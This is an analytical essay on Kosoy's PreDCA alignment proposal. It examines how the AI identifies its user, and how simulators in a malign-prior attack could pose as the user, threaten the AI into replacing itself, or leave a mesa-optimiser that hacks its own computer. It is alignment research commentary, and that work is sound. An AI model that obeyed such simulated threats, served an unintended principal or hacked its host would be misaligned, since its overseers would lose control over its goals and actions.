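In the 2023 version, Kosoy imagined the AI starting up in a room with its user. The user sees all of the AI's outputs, and the AI sees many of the user's through a camera, so early in its history the AI has a short feedback loop only with the user. In the 2022 discussion, she had also replaced the search for the closest agent with a threshold. Any agent inside the threshold counts as a "user", and the AI discards any hypothesis that contains no user or more than one.

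Kosoy did not try these rules on the messier ways in which people start computers. Their wording implies roughly the following:

| Case | All human precursors (first version) | Closest precursor | Exactly one agent inside the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob both read the screen and type | Both, along with all other human precursors | Whoever has the slightly tighter loop | Hypothesis discarded |
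| Alice sets a timer and goes home | Alice, along with the others | Possibly a night guard who looks in | Hypothesis discarded, unless the guard comes in time |
| Dana, an engineer, starts an AI that is meant for Alice | Both, along with the others | Dana | Dana |
| An older AI on the same computer reads every output and replies | Alice, along with the others | The older AI, unless a classifier removes it | Hypothesis discarded, if Alice is also inside |

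When two people share the keyboard, the closest-precursor rule selects one of them as the user, though neither choice seems right. If Bob leans back and Alice leans forward, the AI could serve Alice alone for as long as it runs. Discarding the hypothesis at least avoids choosing the user by how people are sitting.

In an ordinary launch, the person who starts the AI is also there when it begins running. In the unattended start, Alice started the AI, but the night guard may be the one present when it begins running, if he looks in at the right moment. He is a precursor too, because he could have switched off the power before the timer went off. Designers could prevent this by requiring the user to be present, but then PreDCA would partly be a set of instructions for the people who launch the AI.

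In Dana's case, the rule works exactly as written but picks the wrong person, because none of its terms refers to whom the AI is for. If Dana wants Alice to be well served, the AI will serve Alice, but only as far as Dana cares about her. Kosoy made a similar argument about future generations in a separate forum exchange. She wrote that users are the people alive when the AI starts, and that if they want later people to do well, their utility functions already include that wish. This seems less reassuring in an office, where an engineer may care little about a client she has never met.

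The older AI is the most awkward case. The first version of PreDCA ignored previously created AIs as "irrelevant", but the 2023 version has no classifier to exclude them. Software on the same machine receives every output without error and can answer in milliseconds, so it would beat any human on both speed and mutual information. Kosoy's remedy is to keep such agents out. In a footnote to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she warns that the designers must set the threshold for counting as an agent correctly and make sure nobody else is in the room, or risk "the AI version of 'The Fly'", a film in which a teleporter merges a scientist with a fly that got in unnoticed.

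### Could the AI discard the truth?

Suppose Alice follows the instructions, but the cat is near the monitor, where it can see the screen and the camera can see its tail. If the cat's program scores just high enough to count as an agent, the true hypothesis has two users, so the AI discards it. If the designers raise the threshold for agency to exclude the cat but set it too high, Alice no longer counts as an agent either, and the AI discards the true hypothesis for having no user.

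More evidence would not bring the hypothesis back, because the AI would drop it even though it fits every observation. Normally an AI drops a hypothesis because observations contradict it, and with enough observations the true one should win. The test concerns the AI's first moments, so it wouldn't help if the cat left the room later. The remaining hypotheses would be those that fit what the AI sees and contain exactly one user. That user need not be Alice, and under some of these hypotheses could be a simulator inside the threshold. The 2023 specification doesn't include a default if no hypothesis survives.

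Infra-Bayesian theory may soften this problem because it allows a hypothesis to be incomplete and still true. One hypothesis might describe Alice and the computer in detail but leave the space behind the monitor unspecified. Under that hypothesis, the cat's program would not be certain to run, so Alice could be the only user and the AI would keep the hypothesis. But when Alice and Bob share the keyboard, there might also be a true but incomplete hypothesis under which Bob is the user. The AI would then look for a policy that does well by both people, balancing them by the weights of the two hypotheses, which would reflect how easy each person is to describe.

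Kosoy didn't discuss the loss of the true hypothesis in these terms, although her warning about the room shows that she knew a stray agent could ruin the identification. A threshold does tolerate small errors. As she told Soto in the comments, a user whose information takes a little longer to arrive will still be within it. The designers can set it anywhere between Alice's 2 seconds and Bob's minute, as long as that gap exists.

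### One user or many

The first version of PreDCA would have avoided several of these problems by combining the utility functions of all human precursors. If the AI serves everyone, it hardly matters whether Alice or Bob typed the command, and a second person at the keyboard causes no problem. The weakness of this approach is that someone must decide how to combine the values of billions of people, including many who have died.

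In the forum exchange about future generations, Kosoy said that serving many people is an important problem but that it seemed reasonable to solve the single-user case first. She also sketched an approach in which all users bargain, and everyone dies if they fail to agree. Every user would then get an outcome no worse than death. Under Nash bargaining, which the 2023 version uses for a different purpose, that outcome might not be much better than death for someone whom millions of people want to see punished. Kosoy thought that another standard rule, Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining, would protect such a person better because it in effect raises the position of whoever is doing worst, though enormous differences in what people stand to gain might stop this from working. She allowed that the AI might also have to filter out people with extreme preferences, since they could leave the others with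 almost nothing to agree on.

Bargaining gives people a reason to misrepresent what they want. One remedy Kosoy suggested was for the AI to learn from evidence that predates the incentive to lie, though she wondered whether there would be enough of this evidence. PreDCA follows that remedy by inferring a person's values from the program they ran before the AI existed.

In another footnote, Kosoy speculated that the 2023 version may not need to be extended to groups, because the AI could itself arrange "superrational" cooperation among all the agents who could affect whether this AI or similar ones are created. Superrational agents cooperate because each expects others who reason the same way to make the same choice. If that worked, Alice's AI would take account of Bob because he might have built his own AI or stopped hers. People with no such influence would have to rely on the goodwill of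 those who have it.

### Which program is Alice?

Once the AI has identified Alice as the user, it still has to decide which program she is. Her behavior so far is compatible with infinitely many programs, which act the same in the situations she has been in but differ in others. The AI needs a single program because it infers her values from her whole policy.

In the version Kosoy presented in her 2022 talk, the AI chooses the most agentic candidate. Each program's score is its agency g minus the complexity K(U), both measured for the goal U that suits the program best.

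Subtracting K(U) keeps absurd goals from getting the highest score, but an absurd program can still get it. Nobody raised this problem in the published comments. Suppose the program that best describes the real Alice has g = 40 and K(U) = 25, so its score is 15. A rival program returns exactly what she did in every situation so far, mistakes included, and pursues the same goal flawlessly in every situation that has not come up. Its g might be 300, for a score of 275. The AI would prefer the rival, although it describes nobody who has ever lived. K(U) measures the length of the goal and not of the program, so including a list of Alice's past mistakes doesn't lower the rival's score.

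In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy suggests a different rule, writing that some way of choosing between equivalent programs is still needed, "probably based on description complexity". If the AI prefers the shortest program that fits, the rival's list counts against it, because the list grows with every mistake. A program that models how Alice's memory and attention work can produce the same mistakes from a fixed mechanism, so it should be shorter than the rival once the record is long enough.

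In the 2022 discussion, Kosoy also required that any computation an agent supposedly ran be physically present in the world. She reasoned that an agent's policy includes what it asks an outside device, such as a calculator, to compute, so two agents can behave alike in public but reach their decisions differently. If a candidate program for Alice is supposed to have searched a million chess positions before her last move, the search must have left its results somewhere. Kosoy called the condition necessary but perhaps too weak, because the results might be present without being causally connected to what the agent saw. The condition would not exclude the flawless rival, because its extra calculations all belong to situations that never arose.

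### Parts of people, and organisations

The candidates so far have been programs for one person, but programs for something smaller or larger than a person also meet the AI's conditions. People sometimes describe the mind as several agents, each with its own goals. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy replies that the theory may need to be extended to cover this, or may already cover it, because several agents in one head may cooperate so well that they behave like one. She starts with the simplest model, which treats a human as a single agent, and would complicate it only once it is well understood and clearly inadequate.

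Kosoy defends treating Alice as a unit, but her reply does not ensure that the AI will pick that unit. The system that keeps Alice's body temperature steady may have a high agency score, because it achieves a simple goal very well. The causal test excludes that system because it doesn't read the screen. The part of her brain that turns words on a screen into finger movements is harder to exclude, since the whole loop passes through it and it is closer to the keyboard than the rest of her. Whether it counts as an agent depends on whether some simple goal fits its behaviour, and no one has calculated an agency score for anything like a human brain. Kosoy says she doesn't know how the approach would work in practice for humans. She suspects that a later form of the measure would treat some of a person's inner mental life as input and output, which would move the boundary again.

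Mutual information favours larger units, so only the agency score can stop the unit from growing. Suppose the AI displays one of eight symbols on Alice's screen and, independently, switches on one of two lamps in Bob's room. Alice receives 3 bits and Bob receives 1, but together they receive 4. Adding observations can never reduce mutual information, so the pair always scores at least as high as either member, and adding a third agent, such as a cat, cannot lower the pair's score.

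The threshold rule has a related problem with overlapping agents. If Alice is one agent inside the threshold, and Alice together with her notebook is another, the hypothesis contains two users and the AI discards it. The proposal needs a rule for such cases, but neither version has one. The obvious extension of the 2022 rule would be to keep only the most agentic of the overlapping agents. Most organisations would still fail the causal test, since a company that takes a week to react to the AI's first output is as remote as a person in another city. But a small team in the launch room reacts as fast as its members do. If the team pursued a simpler goal than Alice's, and pursued it more competently, it would rank as more agentic than her and become the user.

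## Simulators that pose as the user

PreDCA could also settle on a user who, unlike the night guard and the older AI, exists only in a false hypothesis. The simulator in a simulation hypothesis, which computes everything the AI observes, has a strong claim to be the user under PreDCA's definitions. An AI that believed the hypothesis might work for the simulator instead of Alice.

### Why an AI might believe in a simulator

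The best-known simplicity prior is the Solomonoff prior, also called the universal prior. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) describes it as the set of all Turing machines (idealised computer programs) that output a string without any input, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. To predict a camera's next picture, an AI with this prior keeps the machines whose output matches the pictures so far and bases its prediction on their combined weight.

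*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a sceptical forum post, traces the worry about simulators to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who argued in 2016 that the universal prior may be "malign". Kosoy explained the mechanism to Filan using the standard kind of AI, whose hypotheses need a long rule for translating physics into camera pixels. A simulator can make a shorter rule available by computing what the AI would see on Earth and writing the result into something easy to describe in the simulator's own physics, such as the spins of certain electrons.

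Suppose our laws of physics take 300 bits to describe and the rule for finding the camera takes another 250, while the simulators' universe takes 350 bits and the rule for reading the spins takes 100. The simulation hypothesis is then 100 bits shorter, which makes it about 10³⁰ times as likely before any evidence. The individual lengths are invented, but Kosoy also used a saving of 100 bits as her example. The simulation hypothesis doesn't have to specify the camera, because the simulators choose it themselves when looking for powerful AIs to influence.

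Once the AI is convinced, the simulators control its predictions. They can make it expect something wonderful if it replaces itself with a certain other program, and something horrible if it doesn't. The prediction turns out to be false, but by then the AI has already replaced itself. Filan pointed out that a threat against any disobedience works even better, since an AI that always obeys never finds out whether the threat was real. People call this an acausal attack because the AI works out for itself what such simulators would want, without any signal travelling from them to Earth.

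Christiano later described the scenario from the simulators' point of view, in the comments on Michael Cohen's *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*. A civilisation much older than ours discovers that its physics is a very small Turing machine and suspects that it exists inside somebody's universal prior. It doesn't know which features of its world the machine outputs, so it writes its message into many of them, using unprecedented particle collisions, star-sized clumps of matter and a quadrillion cameras. If the probability that it makes the attempt is 1 per cent, this penalises the hypothesis by about 7 bits.

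Cohen objected that such a civilisation has no information about the output rules. In his example, 3⁸⁰ rules are equally likely, and no amount of intelligence would make its guess better than chance. Christiano replied that the civilisation can ignore the rules it can't influence and exploit many of the others at once. He also thought that a random camera on Earth was a less likely output than a signal designed to be easy to read. Settling this would require a calculation for some realistic physics, and nobody in the exchange had one.

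A reviewer of Xu's article objected instead that simulators who insert false predictions must eventually lose their influence, because Solomonoff induction, given enough data, predicts as well as the best program in any computable world. The reviewer added that this guarantee fails when the world reacts to the predictions, as it does for any AI that acts on them. Cole Wyeth, in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), came to take the argument more seriously for a related reason. Solomonoff induction doesn't account for the fact that it would be running on a computer inside the world, and Wyeth thought simulators might be able to exploit this mistake, though he kept many reservations.

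Kosoy thinks the danger extends well beyond the Solomonoff prior. In her view, it threatens any AI that prefers simple explanations and describes the world in terms of its own observations, once the AI can work out which simple universes contain civilisations that would want to simulate it. Simulators have a reason to target a powerful AI but hardly any reason to target Alice, so the same facts may convince the AI that it is being simulated without convincing Alice that she is.

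This problem can arise even if nobody lives in a simulation. A reader of Soto's summary thought that no safety proposal could survive if an adversary were simulating us, which would make the exercise pointless. Soto answered that the AI could come to believe a simulation hypothesis, and would then act on it, whether or not it was true. Telling the AI to assume that it isn't in a simulation would be a good solution, but nobody knows how to define a simulation in terms that fit every possible physics.

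Infra-Bayesian physicalism removes the largest advantage in simplicity that simulation hypotheses have, because a hypothesis that describes the universe from outside doesn't need a rule for finding the camera. Kosoy gave Filan this as a reason to prefer the theory. A simulation hypothesis could still be simpler than the true one if its laws of physics were simpler, and Soto noted that some simulation hypotheses would be far simpler than our complicated world. If the simulator's laws took 20 fewer bits to describe than ours and the simulation added nothing to the description, the false hypothesis would start with about a million times the weight of the true one.

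### What the simulator gains in PreDCA

In the simulation hypothesis, the simulated Alice and the simulator are both precursors. If the AI picks its closest precursor, it could easily pick the simulator over Alice, since the simulator has direct access to the memory where the AI's inputs and outputs appear.

PreDCA is easier for simulators to attack than an ordinary AI is. An attack on an ordinary AI requires a false prediction, which can be detected. With PreDCA, the simulators' hypothesis can agree with the true one about everything the AI will ever observe and differ only about who the user is, so no observation would count against it. The AI would pursue the simulators' goals on the real Earth, where there may be no simulator to benefit. Even a hypothesis with a minority of the weight could do damage, because the AI looks for a policy that does well across all the hypotheses it has kept.

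### The classifier

Kosoy's first defence was the classifier for benign, malign and irrelevant precursors. To work, it had to detect at least one malign precursor in most of the malign simulation hypotheses by weight. It could therefore miss one simulator as long as it detected another in the same hypothesis.

The agency measure g should help the AI tell simulators from the user, because an agent that can simulate an office full of people probably pursues its goals much more competently than a human. Such an agent also needs a very powerful computer, so the AI could check computing power too. If humans had a g of 30 to 50 and most simulators had more than 200, a cut-off at 100 would exclude most simulators without excluding humans. A simulator with a g of 45 would get through, but the AI might detect it using a rough model of human cognition.

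Some of the classifier's possible mistakes are worse than others. If it labels a simulator as benign, the simulator's values become part of the AI's goal. If it labels the simulator as irrelevant, the AI ignores those values and works for the simulated Alice, though false predictions could still mislead the AI. If it labels Alice as malign, the AI discards the true hypothesis.

Soto doubted that a model of human cognition would help much. The AI searches an enormous space of hypotheses, and simulators in that space can resemble humans as closely as the details of the search allow. The AI would need a very precise model to tell them from humans, but Kosoy had proposed a very rough one. The AI couldn't compensate by checking bodily traits, since it can only check how an agent computes.

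Soto worried mainly about the size of the search, because the AI must consider a vast range of hypotheses to find the true one. The hypotheses it accepts determine what it does, so finding a safe hypothesis might be as hard as finding safe code for an AI, which is the problem PreDCA is supposed to solve. He saw no reason to expect rough filters to work better on hypotheses than on code.

Kosoy replied that she no longer thought the cognitive model or this kind of pruning was necessary. By then she hoped that an AI and a user in close causal contact would converge to compatible beliefs (the agreement conjecture), and she kept only a simpler filter based on causal distance. When she first proposed identifying the user by causal closeness, she had written that the AI would probably still need to detect malign agents, because a cleverly arranged simulation might make one of them qualify as the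 user. Soto later looked for such an arrangement.

### A contest over causal distance

To get closer to the AI than Alice is, a simulator needs fast connections in both directions. Soto suggested that it could read the AI's outputs before the simulated Alice sees them, and let microscopic details of the simulation depend on what the simulator is doing from moment to moment. A faint flicker in the camera image would be enough. The simulator can also slow or stop the simulation, so it could think for a century and still respond before the next tick of the AI's clock, whereas Alice takes 2 seconds by that clock.

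Kosoy answered with the threshold rule, under which the AI keeps a hypothesis only if exactly one agent is within a fixed causal distance. Suppose the designers set the threshold at 10 seconds. Both Alice and the simulator are within it, so the AI discards the hypothesis, and the simulator gains nothing by being faster than Alice.

| Alice | Simulator | What the AI does with the simulation hypothesis |
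|---|---|---|
| Inside the threshold | Inside | Discards it |
| Inside | Outside | Keeps it and works for Alice |
| Outside | Inside | Keeps it and works for the simulator |
| Outside | Outside | Discards it |

The simulator therefore has to move Alice outside the threshold while staying inside it. Soto asked whether it could do this by altering the simulated reality.

Kosoy said it couldn't. The simulation has to match what the AI sees in the ordinary world, because otherwise the AI's observations refute it. It must therefore compute every part of that world the AI can see, including how Alice responds to the AI and how the AI responds in turn. If the camera shows Alice reaching for the keyboard 2 seconds after a message appears, a simulation in which she takes a minute is false.

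A result from information theory that Kosoy didn't mention supports her answer. Information about a message can't increase as it passes through a person. Suppose the AI displays one of eight symbols at random, and Alice's next gesture reveals 2 of the 3 bits in that choice. If the information reached the camera only through her, she must have received at least 2 bits. The AI's records thus set a minimum for how closely she is connected to it. A hypothesis in which her gestures match the symbols by luck would lose 2 bits of weight with every exchange, or a factor of 2²⁰⁰ after 100 exchanges.

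Soto replied that Kosoy's answer holds fully only when the AI is certain about every detail of its surroundings. For example, the AI might know very little about parts of Alice's brain. The simulator could make microscopic changes there so that the effects of the AI's possible actions take longer to travel between her and the AI.

Kosoy answered that the threshold leaves room for such small delays. A hidden delay of 50 milliseconds would move Alice from 2 seconds to 2.05, well short of the 10-second threshold. To exclude her, the simulator would have to add 8 seconds to a response that the camera can record after 2. This defence needs a generous margin. If the designers had set the threshold at 2.01 seconds to exclude a colleague at Alice's shoulder, a 50-millisecond delay would exclude Alice too.

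### A copy of Alice too coarse to be an agent

Kosoy then raised a case she found more concerning, in which the simulation contains only a version of Alice too coarse-grained to register as an agent. The camera shows her face and hands but not her neurons, so a simulator could save effort by computing only what the camera can pick up. Every picture would match what the AI expects, but Alice would be missing from the list of agents. If the simulator were inside the threshold, the AI would take it for its only user.

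The information-theoretic argument doesn't help with this simulation, because it assumes that the responses come from Alice. Here, the simulator's software receives the AI's message and produces a suitable gesture, with no agent called Alice involved. The gestures still depend on the AI's messages as closely as the AI's records require.

A simulation of Alice can leave out so much detail that the simulated Alice no longer qualifies as an agent. Suppose Alice faces ten decisions, each with 16 possible gestures, and achieves her goal only if she makes the one right gesture every time. If she always does, a random policy matches her with probability 1 in 16¹⁰, or 2⁻⁴⁰, so her g is 40. The camera can only sort the gestures into four groups, and the coarse simulation computes only the group. A random choice among four groups matches the coarse Alice with probability 1 in 4¹⁰, or 2⁻²⁰, so her g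 is 20. If an agent needs a g of at least 30, only the real Alice qualifies.

This is the reverse of the problem in Soto's shock room, where the theory was right not to infer a person from a single bit. A camera's view of Alice contains far more than one bit, but far less than everything her program returns. The theory specifies no level of detail at which a simulated person starts to count. Long conversations would force the simulator to add detail, but the test for the user concerns the AI's first moments, when a crude copy might be enough.

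Kosoy suggested two possible solutions, and said that understanding these points fully would probably take more of the mathematics. One is to define a "coarse-grained agent" and let such agents be candidate users. In the example, simply lowering the required g to 15 would admit the coarse Alice but might also admit the cat, and the AI would then discard the true hypothesis for having two users. A workable definition would have to admit a coarse version of a competent agent without admitting agents that are merely less competent. It would also have to treat Alice and a coarse description of her as the same candidate, or the AI would count her twice in the real world and discard the true hypothesis.

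The simulator's location then determines how accurately the AI must read the coarse Alice's values. If the simulator is also inside the threshold, the AI only has to notice that there are two candidates and discard the hypothesis. If the simulator is outside, the coarse Alice becomes the user, and the AI infers its goal from a program that leaves out much of what the full Alice would do. The definition would have to ensure that this goal is close to the one the AI would infer from the full Alice.

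Kosoy also suggests that a new definition may be unnecessary. Perhaps everything that looks like an agent at a coarse level already qualifies under the existing definition, with much the same loss function (a utility function with the sign reversed). In that case the coarse Alice would already be on the list, and her goal would be nearly right. Establishing this would require a proof that any program that looks like Alice to the AI's sensors scores high enough on g to count as an agent. The example with 16 gestures suggests that this can't hold for every sensor and every required g, so the theorem would need a condition on how much the AI can see. A second proof would have to show that programs that look alike to the AI have similar goals, even though they may differ in all the situations it never observes.

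## Whether a theorem could exclude false hypotheses about the user

Each defence against simulators so far deals with one arrangement, and someone may always think of another. Kosoy hopes to replace these defences with a theorem by proving her agreement conjecture. If she succeeds, a false hypothesis could mislead the AI about its user only if the user ought to believe it too.

### The agreement conjecture

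Kosoy modelled the conjecture on a theorem Robert Aumann proved in 1976. According to the theorem, if two people start from the same prior and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that each person knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

Kosoy's version from 2022 has five conditions, stated here for the AI and Alice:

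1. They share the same physical universe.
2. They have a tight causal relationship, so that each can see what the other sees.
3. Neither gives itself a privileged location in the universe.
4. They start from similar or compatible priors.
5. They have similar utility functions. (Kosoy marked this one "maybe needed?")

Kosoy conjectured that the two agents' beliefs would then become similar or compatible, even if translating between their points of view is complicated. Unlike Aumann, she doesn't assume that the agents know each other's beliefs. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she restates the conjecture more briefly. Two agents will converge to similar posteriors (beliefs after seeing the evidence) if they reason by infra-Bayesian physicalism, live in the same universe, start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. This version leaves out the utility functions, and she doesn't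 explain why.

### Why Alice would have to believe it too

If the AI and Alice were both standard agents, they might never agree, because each would need its own rule for finding its observations. In the simulators' attack, the simulators made the AI's camera pictures easy to find but had no reason to do the same for what Alice sees. Her rule therefore has to locate her eyes inside the memory of their computer, which might take 400 bits in that example's invented numbers.

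| Agent | Real world | Simulation | Simpler hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, as a standard agent | 300 + 250 = 550 bits | 350 + 100 = 450 bits | Simulation, by 100 bits |
| Alice, as a standard agent | 300 + 250 = 550 bits | 350 + 400 = 750 bits | Real world, by 200 bits |
| Either of them, as a physicalist agent | 300 bits | 350 bits | Real world, by 50 bits |

Physicalist agents don't need the rule, so the AI and Alice compare the same two numbers.

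They must also agree about which universes could be their own. The AI watches Alice, so a simulation detailed enough to fool it indefinitely has to run Alice's program. If Alice is a physicalist, she expects to experience whatever her program receives there, so she has to take a simulation built to deceive the AI seriously as well. (A simulation with only a coarse version of her is an exception.)

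The shared belief could still be false. If the simulators' laws took 280 bits, the AI and Alice would both favour the simulation by 20 bits. Kosoy can accept this because she defines alignment by the user's beliefs. If the AI makes a mistake that Alice would also make, it is still doing what she would want given her beliefs.

Kosoy concluded that if the conjecture is true, the AI will converge to hypotheses that all contain Alice in a causal relationship that confirms her as the user. PreDCA could then work without its classifier.

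But the conjecture doesn't cover who else is in the causal loop. The AI and Alice might agree on a hypothesis in which a simulator is also close to the AI. If the AI serves its closest precursor, it will then serve the simulator. The rule that discards any hypothesis with more than one user prevents this, but only if the AI's hypotheses are correct about which agents are absent. In the lamp example, the AI could be certain that one program was running but not that another wasn't running. If the same holds for agents near the AI, a theorem could more easily guarantee that the AI finds Alice than that it finds nobody else.

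### Similar goals, and a possible circle

Kosoy doesn't say why agreement might require similar utility functions, but worst-case reasoning could explain it. Suppose the AI and Alice both believe only that the probability of a power cut is between 0.2 and 0.6. Alice needs the power, so she plans as if the probability were 0.6. An AI that stood to gain from a power cut would plan as if it were 0.2. They have the same belief but act as if they disagreed. Kosoy wrote in 2023 that the convergence would hold only in some "behaviorist" sense, because the theory has no real update rule. Beliefs inferred from behaviour can differ just because the agents have different goals.

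If the condition is necessary, the argument may be circular, because the AI has Alice's utility function only if it has already identified her as the user. The theorem would guarantee that an AI with the right goal keeps it, but it wouldn't cover an AI that had started to work for a simulator. Kosoy herself warned that this might make the whole argument "a useless tautology".

She hopes for a solution that resembles a result about programs called FairBots. Two FairBots play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each can read the other's code and cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate. Löb's theorem resolves this seemingly circular dependence. By the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. Let S be "both cooperate". If S is provable, each FairBot will find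 the proof and cooperate, so S is true. The system can prove this conditional statement, so it can prove S, and both programs cooperate.

Kosoy called the analogy vague. The FairBots avoid the circularity because they are programmed to act on a proof. The AI in PreDCA acts on its hypotheses, and nobody has shown how a proof that it will adopt Alice's goal would cause it to adopt that goal.

### Different evidence, priors and abilities

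Alice and the AI may see nearly the same things when they start in one room, but not after the AI has read a million pages overnight. But Kosoy expects the AI to make better decisions than Alice because it will see more evidence. A useful theorem would have to allow for this difference in evidence and show that the AI believes what Alice would believe if she had seen the same evidence.

Alice's prior will also differ from the one that designers give the AI. Kosoy compares this to measuring simplicity in two programming languages, where changing the language changes the length of any description by at most a fixed number of bits. She argues that learning would make the difference irrelevant if every mistake could be undone. Some real-world mistakes can't be, so the difference matters, "but perhaps not critically".

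The choice of language could be critical for hypotheses about the user, because evidence may never distinguish a simulator's hypothesis from the true one. In the table, the real world leads by 50 bits. Suppose that this is the lead in Alice's language, but that the simulators' universe takes 60 fewer bits to describe in the AI's language. The AI would then favour the simulation by 10 bits, while Alice would favour the real world by 50, and no observation would ever resolve their disagreement. Kosoy suggests that the AI may have to rely more heavily on the prior it infers for the user, which could resolve the disagreement if the AI inferred that prior accurately.

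The difference in ability is harder to remove. Alice can't work out which simple universes contain civilisations that want to simulate her or her AI. Kosoy's wording allows for this, because it refers to what the user *should* believe and attributes the remaining differences to the AI's superior reasoning. The theorem would then compare the AI with an idealised Alice who has far more computing power. Nobody could check this comparison by asking the real Alice, because she couldn't tell superior reasoning from an error.

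Alice may not be a physicalist agent either. Kosoy notes that people have historically struggled to accept that they have no special place in the universe. If Alice is a standard agent and the simulators' laws take 280 bits, the AI will believe in the simulation but Alice won't.

For this case Kosoy has sketched a "transcartesian" AI, which gives a special place to the user instead of itself. Each of its hypotheses includes a rule for finding the user's actions and observations in the physical world, and the longer the rule, the less weight the hypothesis gets. Such an AI may accept simulation hypotheses that a physicalist would reject, but Kosoy doesn't count this as an alignment problem because the user would find them compelling too. However, simulators would have a reason to make the user's observations easy to find, since whatever convinced the user would also convince the AI.

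### When the AI can't examine every hypothesis

The conjecture describes what an ideal learner would eventually believe. A real system can't compare every hypothesis about the universe, so it would need shortcuts, and Soto asked Kosoy whether these could introduce dangerous goals.

Training can produce a "mesa-optimiser", a part of the trained system that pursues its own goal. Kosoy argued that in PreDCA any mesa-optimiser must be a hypothesis, because the AI's hypotheses completely determine its actions. Soto replied that part of it could be in the procedure that updates the hypotheses. A brute-force search is too simple to contain part of a mesa-optimiser, but a practical system would use complicated methods to choose which hypotheses to try. Those methods might favour hypotheses that model the human slightly wrongly, in just the way needed to change the AI's actions.

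Suppose two models of Alice fit everything the AI has seen. In one she wants a quieter office, and in the other she wants fewer people in it. If the AI's search finds only the second model, the AI never compares the two, so a theorem about the result of a complete comparison doesn't help.

A reader of Soto's summary raised a similar objection about the search for a policy. Soto had argued that an imperfect search would find roughly the best policy with some random noise, which is unlikely to add up to a harmful goal. The reader replied that the errors need not be random, because an imperfect search also selects for whatever is good at surviving the search. Soto agreed, and added that PreDCA might only have turned the huge space of possible AI designs into an equally huge space of possible shortcuts.

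Kosoy replied that the AI would use an algorithm that converges to the correct hypothesis with high probability "as a mathematical fact (if not proved then at least conjectured)", not the ever more complex shortcuts that Soto's question assumed. She gave two precedents. Support vector machines, a standard method for classifying data, provably converge to the best classifier of their kind. Some algorithms that learn by trial and error provably find the correct model of a world with few possible states, if that model is among those they consider.

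Soto also mentioned that a mesa-optimiser might hack the computer it runs on. Kosoy would treat this as a harmful side effect of running a computation. She hoped to give the AI a prior under which the vast majority of programs are harmless, so that it neither avoids all computation nor is too confident that computation is safe. She expected the agreement theorem to exclude every undesirable hypothesis, but left the theorem's exact assumptions to future work.

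Soto accepted this and said he had overlooked the role of mathematical guarantees in the proposal. But the reader of his summary objected that PreDCA seemed to solve the problem by assuming that an ideal learning theory would arrive later. Soto also found the solution underwhelming while its central piece was missing. He thought Kosoy might have unpublished reasons for optimism, but that others should treat it "with suspicion" until she published them.

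The reader's complaint seems fair. Kosoy's reply shows that the objection doesn't apply to an AI with the right algorithm, and it restates a vague fear about shortcuts as a mathematical problem. But her precedents fall far short of what PreDCA needs. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says that the known practical methods with such guarantees generally assume a world without irreversible mistakes and can't represent sophisticated models of reality. A guarantee about predictions also can't distinguish between two models of Alice that predict the same observations.

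In her notes on learning in infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy writes that learning hypotheses about the physical universe is impossible in general because of "traps", actions whose effects can't be undone. If the only way to find out whether a switch destroys the laboratory is to press it, no algorithm can safely learn the answer. She therefore looks for a guarantee that the AI learns the outputs of programs and uses them to approximate ideal planning under its prior about physics. Who started the AI is partly a physical question, so even with this guarantee, identifying the user would still depend on a good prior.

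### The comparison with cryptography

In another exchange, Soto doubted that any theorem of this kind was attainable because he worried about the size of the search. He argued that no algorithm designed by humans could remove all the attacks.

Kosoy answered that a large variety of attacks doesn't make a defence impossible. Cryptographers have protocols that resist every attack if the assumptions of their model hold and some very plausible conjectures about hard computations are true. Soto conceded the point.

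For some encryption schemes, cryptographers have proved that anyone who could break the scheme could use the same method to factor enormous numbers quickly. If nobody can factor such numbers quickly, no attack works, including attacks that nobody has imagined. Kosoy's informal argument has a similar form. Without examining particular simulations, Kosoy claims that any simulation good enough to fool the AI must contain the user.

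So the number of possible attacks doesn't by itself make such a theorem hopeless. But a cryptographic proof starts with exact definitions of what an attacker can do and what counts as a successful attack, and "tight causal relationship" and "compatible beliefs" don't have such definitions yet. Small changes to a theory can also determine whether agreement holds. *The Quantum Agreement Theorem* (García Díaz, Brandenburger and Scarpa, 2025) shows that a version of Aumann's result holds in quantum mechanics when all the measurements commute (their order makes no difference), but can fail when they don't.

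Even a complete proof would protect only users who satisfy its assumptions. Kosoy points out that a provably secure protocol doesn't help somebody who uses a birthday as a password. In PreDCA, the assumptions might fail because a second agent is in the room or the prior is badly chosen.

### The state of the proofs

As of October 2026, apparently nobody has published a proof of the agreement conjecture or stated it precisely enough for others to try to prove it. Kosoy called it informal in 2023. In a later review of progress, posted under *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she listed new work on quantum mechanics, learning algorithms and bargaining between agents, but no agreement theorem.

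The theory that such a theorem would be about has since changed. Marcus Ogren's 2025 *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives new definitions that remove the monotonicity principle, which Kosoy had called by far the biggest problem with the framework. Removing it makes it easier to regard humans as physicalist agents, as the conjecture requires, but doesn't show that they are.

Appel and Kosoy have also proved bounds on how quickly a learner with Knightian uncertainty approaches the best performance it can guarantee. These results are relevant to the algorithm that Kosoy promised Soto, but they concern a single learner, and an agreement theorem needs two agents that model each other. If Alice predicts the AI by simulating it while the AI simulates Alice, neither simulation ever finishes.

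In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy proposes hiring a third researcher to work with her and Appel. She names several agents learning about one another as one of the group's three main subjects, along with learning from the way the world is built out of parts and agents that reason about their own computations. She mentions Physicalist Superimitation only as "one candidate approach" to alignment. The proposal did not receive funding.

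## Inferring a utility function from a policy

Once the AI has settled on a program for Alice, it has her whole policy and can infer what she wants from it. It gives each possible utility function a weight.

### How the AI weighs a goal

Two formulas determine the weights:

g(G|U) = −log₂ Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G)]

weight of U ∝ 2^(g(G|U) − K(U))

Here G is the agent whose goal the AI is trying to infer, in this case Alice. U(G) is the value of her policy under the utility function U, and U(π) is the value of a random policy π. Each extra bit of g doubles the weight of U, and each extra bit in the description of U halves it.

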